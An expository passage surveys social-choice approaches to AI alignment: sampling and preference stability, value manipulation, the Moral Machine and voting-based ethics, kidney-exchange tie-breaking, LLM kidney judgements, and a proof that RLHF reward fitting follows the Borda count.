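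A designer who has decided whose judgements should count can seldom ask all of those people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest drawing a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They note that earlier work recruited people through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. These services were not designed to supply a cross-section of the people a machine will affect.

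Later projects chose their participants more deliberately but still left people out. Anthropic's public constitution came from American adults who knew something about generative AI, and OpenAI's participants in 19 countries all read English. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied considerably more than the responses of 21 language models did. A broad sample is little use if the responses all have much the same outlook, because people can't choose a view that isn't offered. For the paper's Community Alignment dataset, models were therefore made to produce deliberately contrasting responses. The dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons between responses, made by people who were also in five countries.

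### What people say, what they do and what they would think

People's statements and behaviour can suggest different views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that recorded her driving would learn to go fast, while a car that gave her a questionnaire would learn to save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and either could arguably reveal her true view. If a designer picked the method that gave the result he thought better, he would be making the ethical choice he had hoped to leave to her.

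It isn't obvious whether a hospital should trust what its staff say or what they do. Suppose a nurse says she believes in "sickest first", but on busy nights gives the drug to patients who are likely to recover. She may be failing to live up to her principles under pressure, in which case the hospital should go by what she says. Or she may have learned something on the ward that she has never put into words, and then the hospital should go by her choices.

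Measurements of how people value future benefits vary widely. A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit's value falls with delay. At 5 per cent a year, saving 100 lives in ten years' time is worth about as much as saving 61 today. Baum cites a 2002 review by Shane Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies that estimated people's discount rates from surveys or behaviour. The estimates ranged from −6 per cent, which would make those 100 future lives worth about 186 present ones, to infinity, which would make them worth nothing. Some of the variation arises because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from the method of measurement. The extremes do not show how far apart typical estimates are, but a hospital choosing between a vaccine programme and extra beds for this winter could probably find a study to support either option.

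One response to such inconsistency is to ask what people would think under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but respect what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

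Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky defined three rough quantities for them. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Distance and spread count much more against a wish for the machine to act than against a wish for it to stop. If the results are too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky was still revising these rules as he wrote, and said he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

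Yudkowsky held that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", but he conceded that they choose the starting point. His proposed machine may replace its method of extrapolation if humanity would want that, but it has to use the original method to find out. He allowed that different starting methods might all lead to essentially the same end, or might settle in different places. In the second case, the programmers' initial choice has a permanent effect and gives them a larger vote than anyone else.

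Baum doubts that idealised views are always better. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully from his beliefs about harm to the conclusion that people should stop having children, which would end humanity. Baum thinks Benatar's common-sense views before he took up moral philosophy were probably better. This example assumes that extinction would be bad, and a defender of idealisation could reply that careful thought should be allowed to overturn that assumption. But the example shows that a designer who supports idealising people's views in principle may reject the views that result.

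The designer must also decide whether to imagine people thinking alone or together. Yudkowsky wanted them to think together because he thought social contact contributes to niceness. Baum points out that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

### Asking the same question twice

A designer who settles for an ordinary survey still needs to know whether people would give the same answers a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another. Each person was to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their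 features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everybody agreed. On controversial pairs across the two studies, they did so about 82 to 90 per cent of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. About 63 per cent of answers favoured the first patient, and people gave their own usual answer 86 per cent of the time.

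That 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because the scale starts at 50, since even someone who tossed a coin would give one of the two answers at least half the time. A person who has an 86 per cent chance of picking her usual patient each time will contradict herself in about 24 per cent of pairs of answers. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain much of this inconsistency, since the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. People changed their answers more often on pairs of patients they found difficult. Boerstler and colleagues also report an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

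Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger test in which each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and alcohol use. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided as well as the occasional answer.

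Some participants took fewer features into account as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. The choices alone do not show the cause of a change. Someone who stops considering five of the eight features may have realised that they don't matter, or may just want to finish the survey. Keeping only the people who answer consistently would favour those with simple views, because participants whose models used more features were less consistent.

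The effect of instability on a collective decision depends partly on the size of the group. Suppose 53 of a hospital's 100 staff usually favour A and 47 usually favour B, but each independently votes against their usual view 14 per cent of the time. B would then win more than one vote in five. With 10,000 staff divided in the same proportions, B would almost never win. Larger groups cancel out independent changes in judgement, as they do independent errors under the jury theorem, but not shared changes, such as a reaction to a recent scandal.

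### Changing society's views on purpose

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that alters society's combined values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took the action. Social choice theorists have mostly used the word for people who misreport their views under a fixed rule. Baum's definition also covers changing whose views count, what those people believe and how designers combine their beliefs.

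| Decision | Manipulation by designers | Manipulation once the design is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, because changing the method changes the design |

Baum's most extreme case involves two countries. One builds a powerful machine that will follow the combined values of everyone alive. The other has spent its money on weapons and kills the first country's whole population, so the machine adopts the killers' values. A rule that counts all living people does not forbid this, because the dead no longer have standing. Most societies have outlawed killing, but designers who live under a dictatorship may have no law that came from the people to appeal to. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard independent of society's combined views to say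 which manipulations are bad.

If a machine counts only the judgements of living people, past violence also affects the result. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if not for genocide, and that they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do.

Some manipulations are good, such as teaching ethics, which changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who had standing. A designer could try to block the bad ones by recording everyone's views before anyone knew about the machine. That would remove the motive to kill or re-educate rivals, but it would exclude anything people learned afterwards. Baum suggests a hybrid that mainly maximises total experienced welfare, and consults society wherever doing so does not significantly reduce that welfare. This limits the damage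 a manipulator can do, but the designer has to choose the theory of welfare and decide what counts as a significant reduction.

### Combining values, uncertainty and people

The hybrid has to combine facts about people's welfare as well as their opinions. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik (2025), distinguishes these two tasks and adds a third. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as harm and fairness, into one evaluation. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the situations a machine might be in and the moral theories that might be right. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

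Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War.

| Factor | Remove the post | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| It is historically important | − | + |

Counting the plus signs gives one for removing the post and two for leaving it up. Another method scores each option by its most decisive factor. If the decisive factor is historical importance for removing the post and the child's nakedness for leaving it up, both options get a minus and they tie. The system then needs a rule for deciding which options are permissible based on their evaluations. Only leaving the post up is permissible if an option must have two plus signs, while neither option is permissible if any minus is a veto.

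The list of factors can matter as much as the method. Baum and Slavkovik mention that the girl in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive, but leave this out of the count. If that fact counted in favour of removal and against leaving the post up, each option would have two plus signs. The priority method breaks their condition for combining values that an extra favourable factor must always improve an option's evaluation, because under that method it makes no difference that the photograph is in the public domain. A designer therefore cannot consistently accept both the condition and the method, and someone who thinks that a child's dignity outweighs any number of lesser benefits will reject the condition.

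For uncertainty, Baum and Slavkovik use a version of expected choiceworthiness that also covers doubt about the situation. The value of an option a is

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c),

where c is a possible context, v is a possible way of evaluating options, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that both are correct. Suppose removing the post scores 0 in every case. One theory stresses historical memory and gives leaving it up +2 if the readers are adults and +1 if they are children. Another stresses dignity and gives it −1 and −3. The system thinks the theories equally likely. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the readers are children, leaving the post up scores 0.2, so it stays. If the chance is 40 per cent, leaving it up scores −0.1, so the system removes it.

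Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation cannot replace the other kinds and "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to somewhere harder to see. If a company asks its users whether to remove the photograph, each user still has to weigh the child's dignity against history, but does so privately, and the company sees only the answers. The company must also decide whether to consult Phan Thi Kim Phúc, whether to show users the accompanying article, and how large a majority it needs. Some choices perhaps should not go to a vote at all. Someone who considers nudity wrong may want her own phone to block such pictures, and Baum and Slavkovik think that letting other users overrule her would violate her autonomy.

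### How far the two sides disagree

Baum and Slavkovik frame their argument as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who want developers to use social choice theory to handle conflicting human feedback. Developers who train one model on many people's feedback already combine it, often by an obscure or flawed method. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberately chosen method to be fairer, to give more accurate feedback on questions of truth, and to be more widely accepted. In one of their proposals, a jury rather than a single person ranks the responses to each prompt, and an explicit rule combines the jury's rankings before training continues.

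Conitzer and colleagues, like Seth Baum, ask whom to consult, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. They don't claim that aggregating judgements avoids moral choices. They also show how much the method matters, using an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 9 | B-C-A |
| 4 | C-A-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |

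The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs method breaks by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, so B wins. Baum and Slavkovik would say that the rankings do not determine which method is right. But a developer who knew no social choice theory might not realise that there was a choice of method.

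Seth Baum's objection to wise crowds also does not defeat the claim about accuracy, because Conitzer and colleagues make that claim about facts, which have a standard independent of anyone's ethics. They are also cautious about correcting people's answers for bias to reach idealised views. They ask whether the "true" values behind those answers really exist, and whether someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

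The two sides mainly disagree about what to do once these choices are explicit. Conitzer and colleagues want to involve a variety of people and find better ways to combine their views. Seth Baum thinks that a designer who has to make so many ethical decisions anyway might reasonably choose an ethical theory instead, and that whether future generations count can matter more than whether anybody is consulted. Baum and Slavkovik are closer to Conitzer and colleagues than their criticism suggests. They do not reject social aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge.

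Designers who consult people about which rule to use still make a moral choice about whom to ask, but this can be an improvement on choosing the rule themselves. Hospital staff who will never agree on whether a lottery is fairer than "sickest first" may still agree that patients should have a say, and they can settle that before they know which rule it will favour. Seth Baum acknowledges that consulting society can reduce how far designers impose their own views. This is a good reason to consult people who can speak for themselves, provided the designer publishes the decisions about whom to ask and how. It is a much weaker reason for animals and future generations, because the designer must judge their interests with or without a consultation.

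## Learning a moral voting rule from people's choices

When a self-driving car's brakes fail, there is no time to survey the public. Designers who want the car to act on the public's moral views have to ask people about sample cases in advance and extrapolate from their answers to the situation the car faces. From about 2016, researchers tried this for car crashes, food donations and kidney transplants.

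### The Moral Machine

The largest set of sample cases came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma showed a car with failed brakes and two groups of one to five characters. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The 20 possible characters included a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters, with two dilemmas for each. The website also randomly varied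 which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of age by comparing how often visitors spared young characters with how often they spared old ones. They averaged over all the other features, which varied at random and so should not have favoured either side. The difference was 49 percentage points. When a dilemma sets young against old, the two shares add up to 100 per cent, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. This average could mean that every visitor spared the young three times in four, or that half the visitors always spared the young and the other half ignored age.

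The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues compared the results with the rules that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017, which were then the only official guidelines of their kind. The commission agreed with the visitors that human life comes before animal life. But it wanted to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the visitors' strong preference for sparing the young.

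Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine average effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters.

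The visitors were volunteers who had found the website. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the American population by gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting cannot correct for differences between people who enjoy such a game and people of the same age and income who would find it distasteful. The data are therefore good evidence that sparing the young is popular among internet users in many countries, but weaker evidence of how popular it is in any one country. They provide little evidence about the views of people who are rarely online, whom self-driving cars will also affect.

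### From clicks to a decision rule

The website was built to study people, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used its data to build a decision rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* uses 18,254,285 of the website's comparisons, from 1,303,778 voters. The system works in four steps.

The method first collects each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes. It describes an outcome x by 23 numbers, which cover how many of each type of character are involved, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

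Second, it fits a model to each voter. The model gives voter i a weight for every feature, written together as βᵢ, and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. It assumes that people's answers vary somewhat at random, so that the chance of choosing x over z is

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ·x − βᵢ·z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores one point more than z, the voter picks x 84 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points more, 98 per cent. The system chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

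Third, it averages all the voters' weights into one set, β̂. It does this in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models. Fourth, when the car faces a new dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

The second step had very little data, since voters made only about 14 comparisons each on average, fewer than the number of weights the system had to estimate for each of them. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate models. They report that Richard Kim and co-authors later improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help to estimate each person's weights. This method also pulls the model of anyone with unusual views towards the majority, especially if that person answered few questions.

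### Why the voting rules agree

The fourth step doesn't seem to involve a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues used a condition they call swap-dominance to prove that the choice between plurality, Borda and other voting rules doesn't change the winner in their system, although voting rules can generally pick different winners from the same ballots.

Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Suppose 100 hospital staff rank A (most years gained), B (sickest first) and C (the lottery) as follows.

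| Ranking with A above B | Staff | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 30 | B-A-C | 20 |
| A-C-B | 20 | B-C-A | 12 |
| C-A-B | 10 | C-B-A | 8 |

The number on the left is larger in every row, so A swap-dominates B. A also swap-dominates C. A has the most first places, wins the Borda count and beats both other rules head to head.

Any rule will choose A here, possibly in a tie with B, if it treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never makes an option lose because a voter ranks it higher. Suppose instead that such a rule chose B and rejected A. Now let the surplus voters in each row (ten, eight and two) swap A and B on their ballots. That raises B and lowers A, so the rule must still choose B and reject A. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the names A and B swapped, so a rule that treats options alike must now choose A and reject B,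 which is a contradiction.

In the earlier committee of five, three members ranked A-B-C and two ranked B-C-A. A-B-C has more supporters than B-A-C, but A-C-B has fewer than B-C-A, so neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. This is why the Condorcet method could pick A while the Borda count picked B.

Such disagreements cannot arise in the system's fourth step. The averaged model represents society as one set of weights plus random variation, and in such a model an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Noothigattu and colleagues also show that the Borda count is stable under this model. If some options drop out but at least one winner remains, the remaining winners are still the winners. The lottery therefore can no longer affect the choice between A and B.

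The voting rules agree because the third step averages the individual models, which removes the kind of disagreement that would lead the rules to different choices. Without averaging, a majority vote based on accurate models of the doctor, the nurse and the patient could still produce a cycle. Averaging replaces the three people with one imaginary person whose answers vary at random but whose scores cannot form a cycle.

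### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second and third steps separately. For the second, they simulated 20 voters with known weights and checked how often the fitted models and the true models gave the same winner from five options. For the third, they checked how often the averaged model gave the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models.

| Step | Data | Same winner |
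|---|---|---|
| Fitting models | 10 features, 30 answers per voter | 84.3% |
| Fitting models | 10 features, 100 answers per voter | 92.4% |
| Fitting models | 20 features, 30 answers per voter | 74.6% |
| Fitting models | 20 features, 100 answers per voter | 88.2% |
| Averaging | Simulated voters, five options | up to 93.9% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine, two options | 98.2% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine, ten options | 95.1% |

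The 98.2 per cent is the easiest figure to misread because it compares two calculations that start from the same fitted models. If the models misrepresent the voters, both calculations can be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test the fitting step on the real data as they did in simulation, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together. The simulation with 20 features and 30 answers is closest to their situation, though the real voters gave about half as many answers. But a larger electorate helps. Doubling the simulated voters from 20 to 40 raised the first figure in the table from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent.

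### What averaging loses

Suppose 70 of a hospital's 100 staff care only about the years of life a patient would gain, and 30 care only about urgency. The first group's weights for years and urgency are (1, 0), the second group's are (0, 1), and the average across all 100 is (0.7, 0.3). When one patient would gain more years and another is sicker, the 30 get their way only if the difference in urgency is more than about 2.3 times the difference in years gained, both measured on the model's scales.

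In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how often this happens. They treated each group's weights as an arrow of length one and assumed that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The two groups then disagree more often as the angle between their arrows widens. Their model gives these results for a minority of 30 per cent.

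| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas they dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The averaged weights treat the minority better than majority rule does, because if the staff voted on each case, the 70 per cent majority would win every dispute. But the minority still always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and it wins least when it disagrees most, which is a reasonable complaint against a system meant to represent everybody.

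According to the table, if the Moral Machine's voters had formed two firm camps at 90°, the averaged model would have picked the minority's choice in about 13 per cent of two-option dilemmas and so matched a vote in about 87 per cent. The actual match was 98.2 per cent, which suggests that the fitted voters were not divided in this way, although real crashes do not vary evenly in every direction.

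Averaging can also erase a consideration that everyone thinks is important. Suppose half the staff would favour patients with children, and the other half would count children against a patient by the same amount because they think parents already get too much priority. The average weight is zero, so the machine ignores whether a patient has children, although none of the staff think it should.

People who answer more consistently may also have more influence on the average, because the model assumes equally large random variation for everyone and so gives them larger weights. If two patients differ by one unit of urgency, a nurse who picks the sicker one 84 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1, while a doctor who does so 98 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2. The doctor then has twice as much influence on the average, although she may just have a simpler view. Feffer and colleagues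 avoid this by giving both groups weight vectors of equal magnitude.

Groups that know how the average works can also misreport their views. If the 70 claim weights of (0.90, −0.43), as though urgency counted against a patient, they cancel out the urgency weight of the 30. The average becomes (0.63, 0), which ranks patients exactly as the 70 wanted. The 30 could exaggerate in turn, and Feffer and colleagues found that the two sides do not always reach a point where neither wants to change its report. When they do, the majority wins every dispute. Misreporting was probably a minor problem for the Moral Machine, since visitors' clicks did not control any cars, but it would be a serious one for a hospital whose staff knew that their answers would decide who got the drug.

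### Food donations and kidneys

Two other projects from the same period dealt with allocations more like the hospital's. Some of the researchers behind the voting system developed one of them, WeBuildAI, with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When someone donates food, the non-profit has to choose among hundreds of possible recipients, such as food pantries.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe the voters as a few dozen people with a stake in the result: representatives of donor and recipient organisations, volunteers who deliver the food, and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the voters' models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. WeBuildAI used the Borda count to combine the preferences the models predicted. The system therefore changed who decides where a donation goes, but the 90 per cent figure does not show whether more food reached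 needier places. The people who eat the food were represented only through the organisations that serve them.

The other project concerned kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. Two or more such pairs can swap donors, and an algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets allow the same maximum number. For example, a patient with blood type A and a type B donor could swap with either of two pairs that have a type B patient and a type A donor. Only one of the type B patients can be included, and the standard algorithm may pick either.

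Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break these ties. They first asked 100 people recruited online which patient features an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to.

| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour | 53 | 5 |
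| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised age's score. Freedman and colleagues kept the top three features and gave each two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and another 289 people judged every pair. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94 per cent of the comparisons that included that type, and the old, healthy, light drinker in 56 per cent.

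Freedman and colleagues turned all the answers into one weight for each type of patient, without first modelling each person or holding a vote. Roughly, if one type has nine times the weight of another, a randomly chosen respondent should prefer it nine times out of ten. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such weights as measures of social benefit. If 90 per cent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, saving the young patient is not necessarily nine times as valuable, because each of those people might think it only slightly better.

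In simulations, the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the patient types. But using the weights instead of treating all patients alike significantly changed the chances of a transplant for patients in pairs with blood types in low demand. Their chances rose or fell depending on their priority. The researchers had decided that the number of transplants came first, so the algorithm never gave up a transplant to help a preferred patient. The public's answers therefore affected only the choice between options with the same number of transplants.

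Freedman and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and said that doctors, policymakers and patients would need to take part in any real use. Later studies, such as the repeated surveys of kidney choices, found that people often contradict their earlier answers, which is another reason not to read much into the exact weights.

### Asking a language model instead

Instead of surveying people, a hospital could ask a language model which patient should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared people's answers with those of nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

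In one test, patients differed by age, drinking and number of dependents. The models usually agreed with most people when only age or drinking varied, but they were less reliable when the number of dependents varied, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. On Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, the models and the 289 people ranked the same two types of patient highest and the same two lowest. For the types ranked in between, people put youth ahead of light drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

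Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs from the earlier research on the stability of moral preferences. The models made the same choice as people on pairs where more than 90 per cent of people agreed. On several contested pairs, most models consistently chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

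The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17 per cent of human answers in the first test went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's repeated answers. Whether this is a fault depends on how the hospital uses the model. If 83 per cent of people would give a kidney to Anna rather than Ben, a hospital following the majority would always give it to her, and few people would want it to choose Ben 17 per cent of the time just to match the survey. But if staff treat the model's answers as a guide to public opinion, they will not learn that people disagree.

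When Dickerson and colleagues let respondents flip a coin, people did so in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Rewording this option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. Dickerson and colleagues treat choosing the coin as a sign of indecision, but it may instead reflect a firm moral view, since people at the hospital who support a lottery would choose it without hesitation.

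Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on the judgements of 132 people, using 30 of the 40 answers each person had given about pairs. When coin flips were not allowed, training raised the best model's accuracy on the remaining answers from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When coin flips were allowed, the trained models began to use them, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

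### Do popular answers have any authority?

Critics of all these systems can object that a popular answer to an artificial question has no moral authority. The questions were artificial because visitors to the Moral Machine knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car would have only probabilities. Visitors also could not choose which features the scenarios described. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help decide who lives.

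Forced choices can also hide the view that a feature should not count. Suppose 80 per cent of visitors think social status should be irrelevant, and 20 per cent always save the executive over the homeless person. The website gave the 80 per cent no way to say this, so they would choose on other grounds and spare each character equally often. The result would be a 20-point preference for executives. If a designer then averaged everyone's weights, the car would save the executive whenever other things were equal, against the views of four fifths of the voters. Freedman and colleagues reduced this risk by first asking which features ought to count.

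Noothigattu and colleagues answer the general objection by pointing out that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the correct ethical principles to program into a machine, and designers need a rule for the car now. They borrow the idea that designers can instead use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". The car would use the vote only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do. Designers could add ethical principles later, as people agreed on them, and keep the vote for whatever those principles left open.

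This is a good argument for having some procedure, but it does not show that popular answers approximate the right ones. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error from careless or uninformed answers to cancel out in a large crowd, but shared prejudices would not cancel out, as with the jury theorem. If there is no right answer, the system is only a way of settling the matter fairly, and then it is hard to see why volunteers on a website should settle it for everyone else.

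Awad and colleagues claim less for their data. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, but that a government that refuses to give children priority should be ready to explain why, because there will be an outcry when a car kills a child. They also hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. The dilemmas are well suited to helping governments anticipate public anger, which requires knowing what people think even when they are wrong.

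The food donation system has a better claim to authority than the car. It had a few dozen voters instead of 1.3 million, but most of them knew the work and would have to live with the results. Extending the method to decisions that require reasons is harder to defend. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the voting system, lists assistance in judicial deliberation among its possible uses. A defendant who asks why she lost her case is owed an explanation based on the law and the evidence, which an average of other people's weights does not provide.

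## What training on pooled comparisons computes

The systems for self-driving cars and food donations modelled each voter separately and then combined the models. Developers of language models usually pool everyone's answers instead and fit one score to the whole pool, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this amounts to using a voting rule, even when the developers did not mean to choose one.

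### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot to answer the question "Who should get the last dose?" First, a language model writes several responses, and people compare them two at a time and pick the one they prefer. The developer records the question, the preferred response and the rejected one. If people rank more than two responses at once, the developer often splits the ranking into pairs.

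The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response i to response j is

P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that minimise the loss

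L = Σ log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))),

with one term for each recorded comparison. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred one leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of response i would be proportional to

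π₀(i) · exp(β r(i)),

where π₀(i) is the original probability and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

These formulas don't include who made each choice, so firm disagreement looks the same as a weak preference that everyone shares, as it does in the Moral Machine's averages. The model assumes a shared preference, which is reasonable when people are estimating the same thing, such as which of two summaries is more accurate. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that this assumption suits questions of value less well, because people can legitimately disagree about them.

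### Why the scores follow the Borda count

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that fitting the reward model ranks responses by Borda score. The proof assumes that the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer one response to the other in every pair, that the model can give each response any score, and that some set of finite scores minimises the loss.

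Let D(j) be the share of response j among the responses that people see, and let P(i over j) now stand for the true share of people who prefer i to j. The Borda score of i is its average win rate against a randomly drawn response:

B(i) = Σⱼ D(j) · P(i over j).

A comparison of i with itself counts as half a win. When the shares are equal, ranking responses by this average gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

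At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Differentiating the loss with respect to r(i) gives

D(i) · Σⱼ D(j) · [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i over j)],

and setting this to zero gives

B(i) = Σⱼ D(j) · σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for i. For a fixed set of scores r(j), it is the same increasing function of r(i) for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

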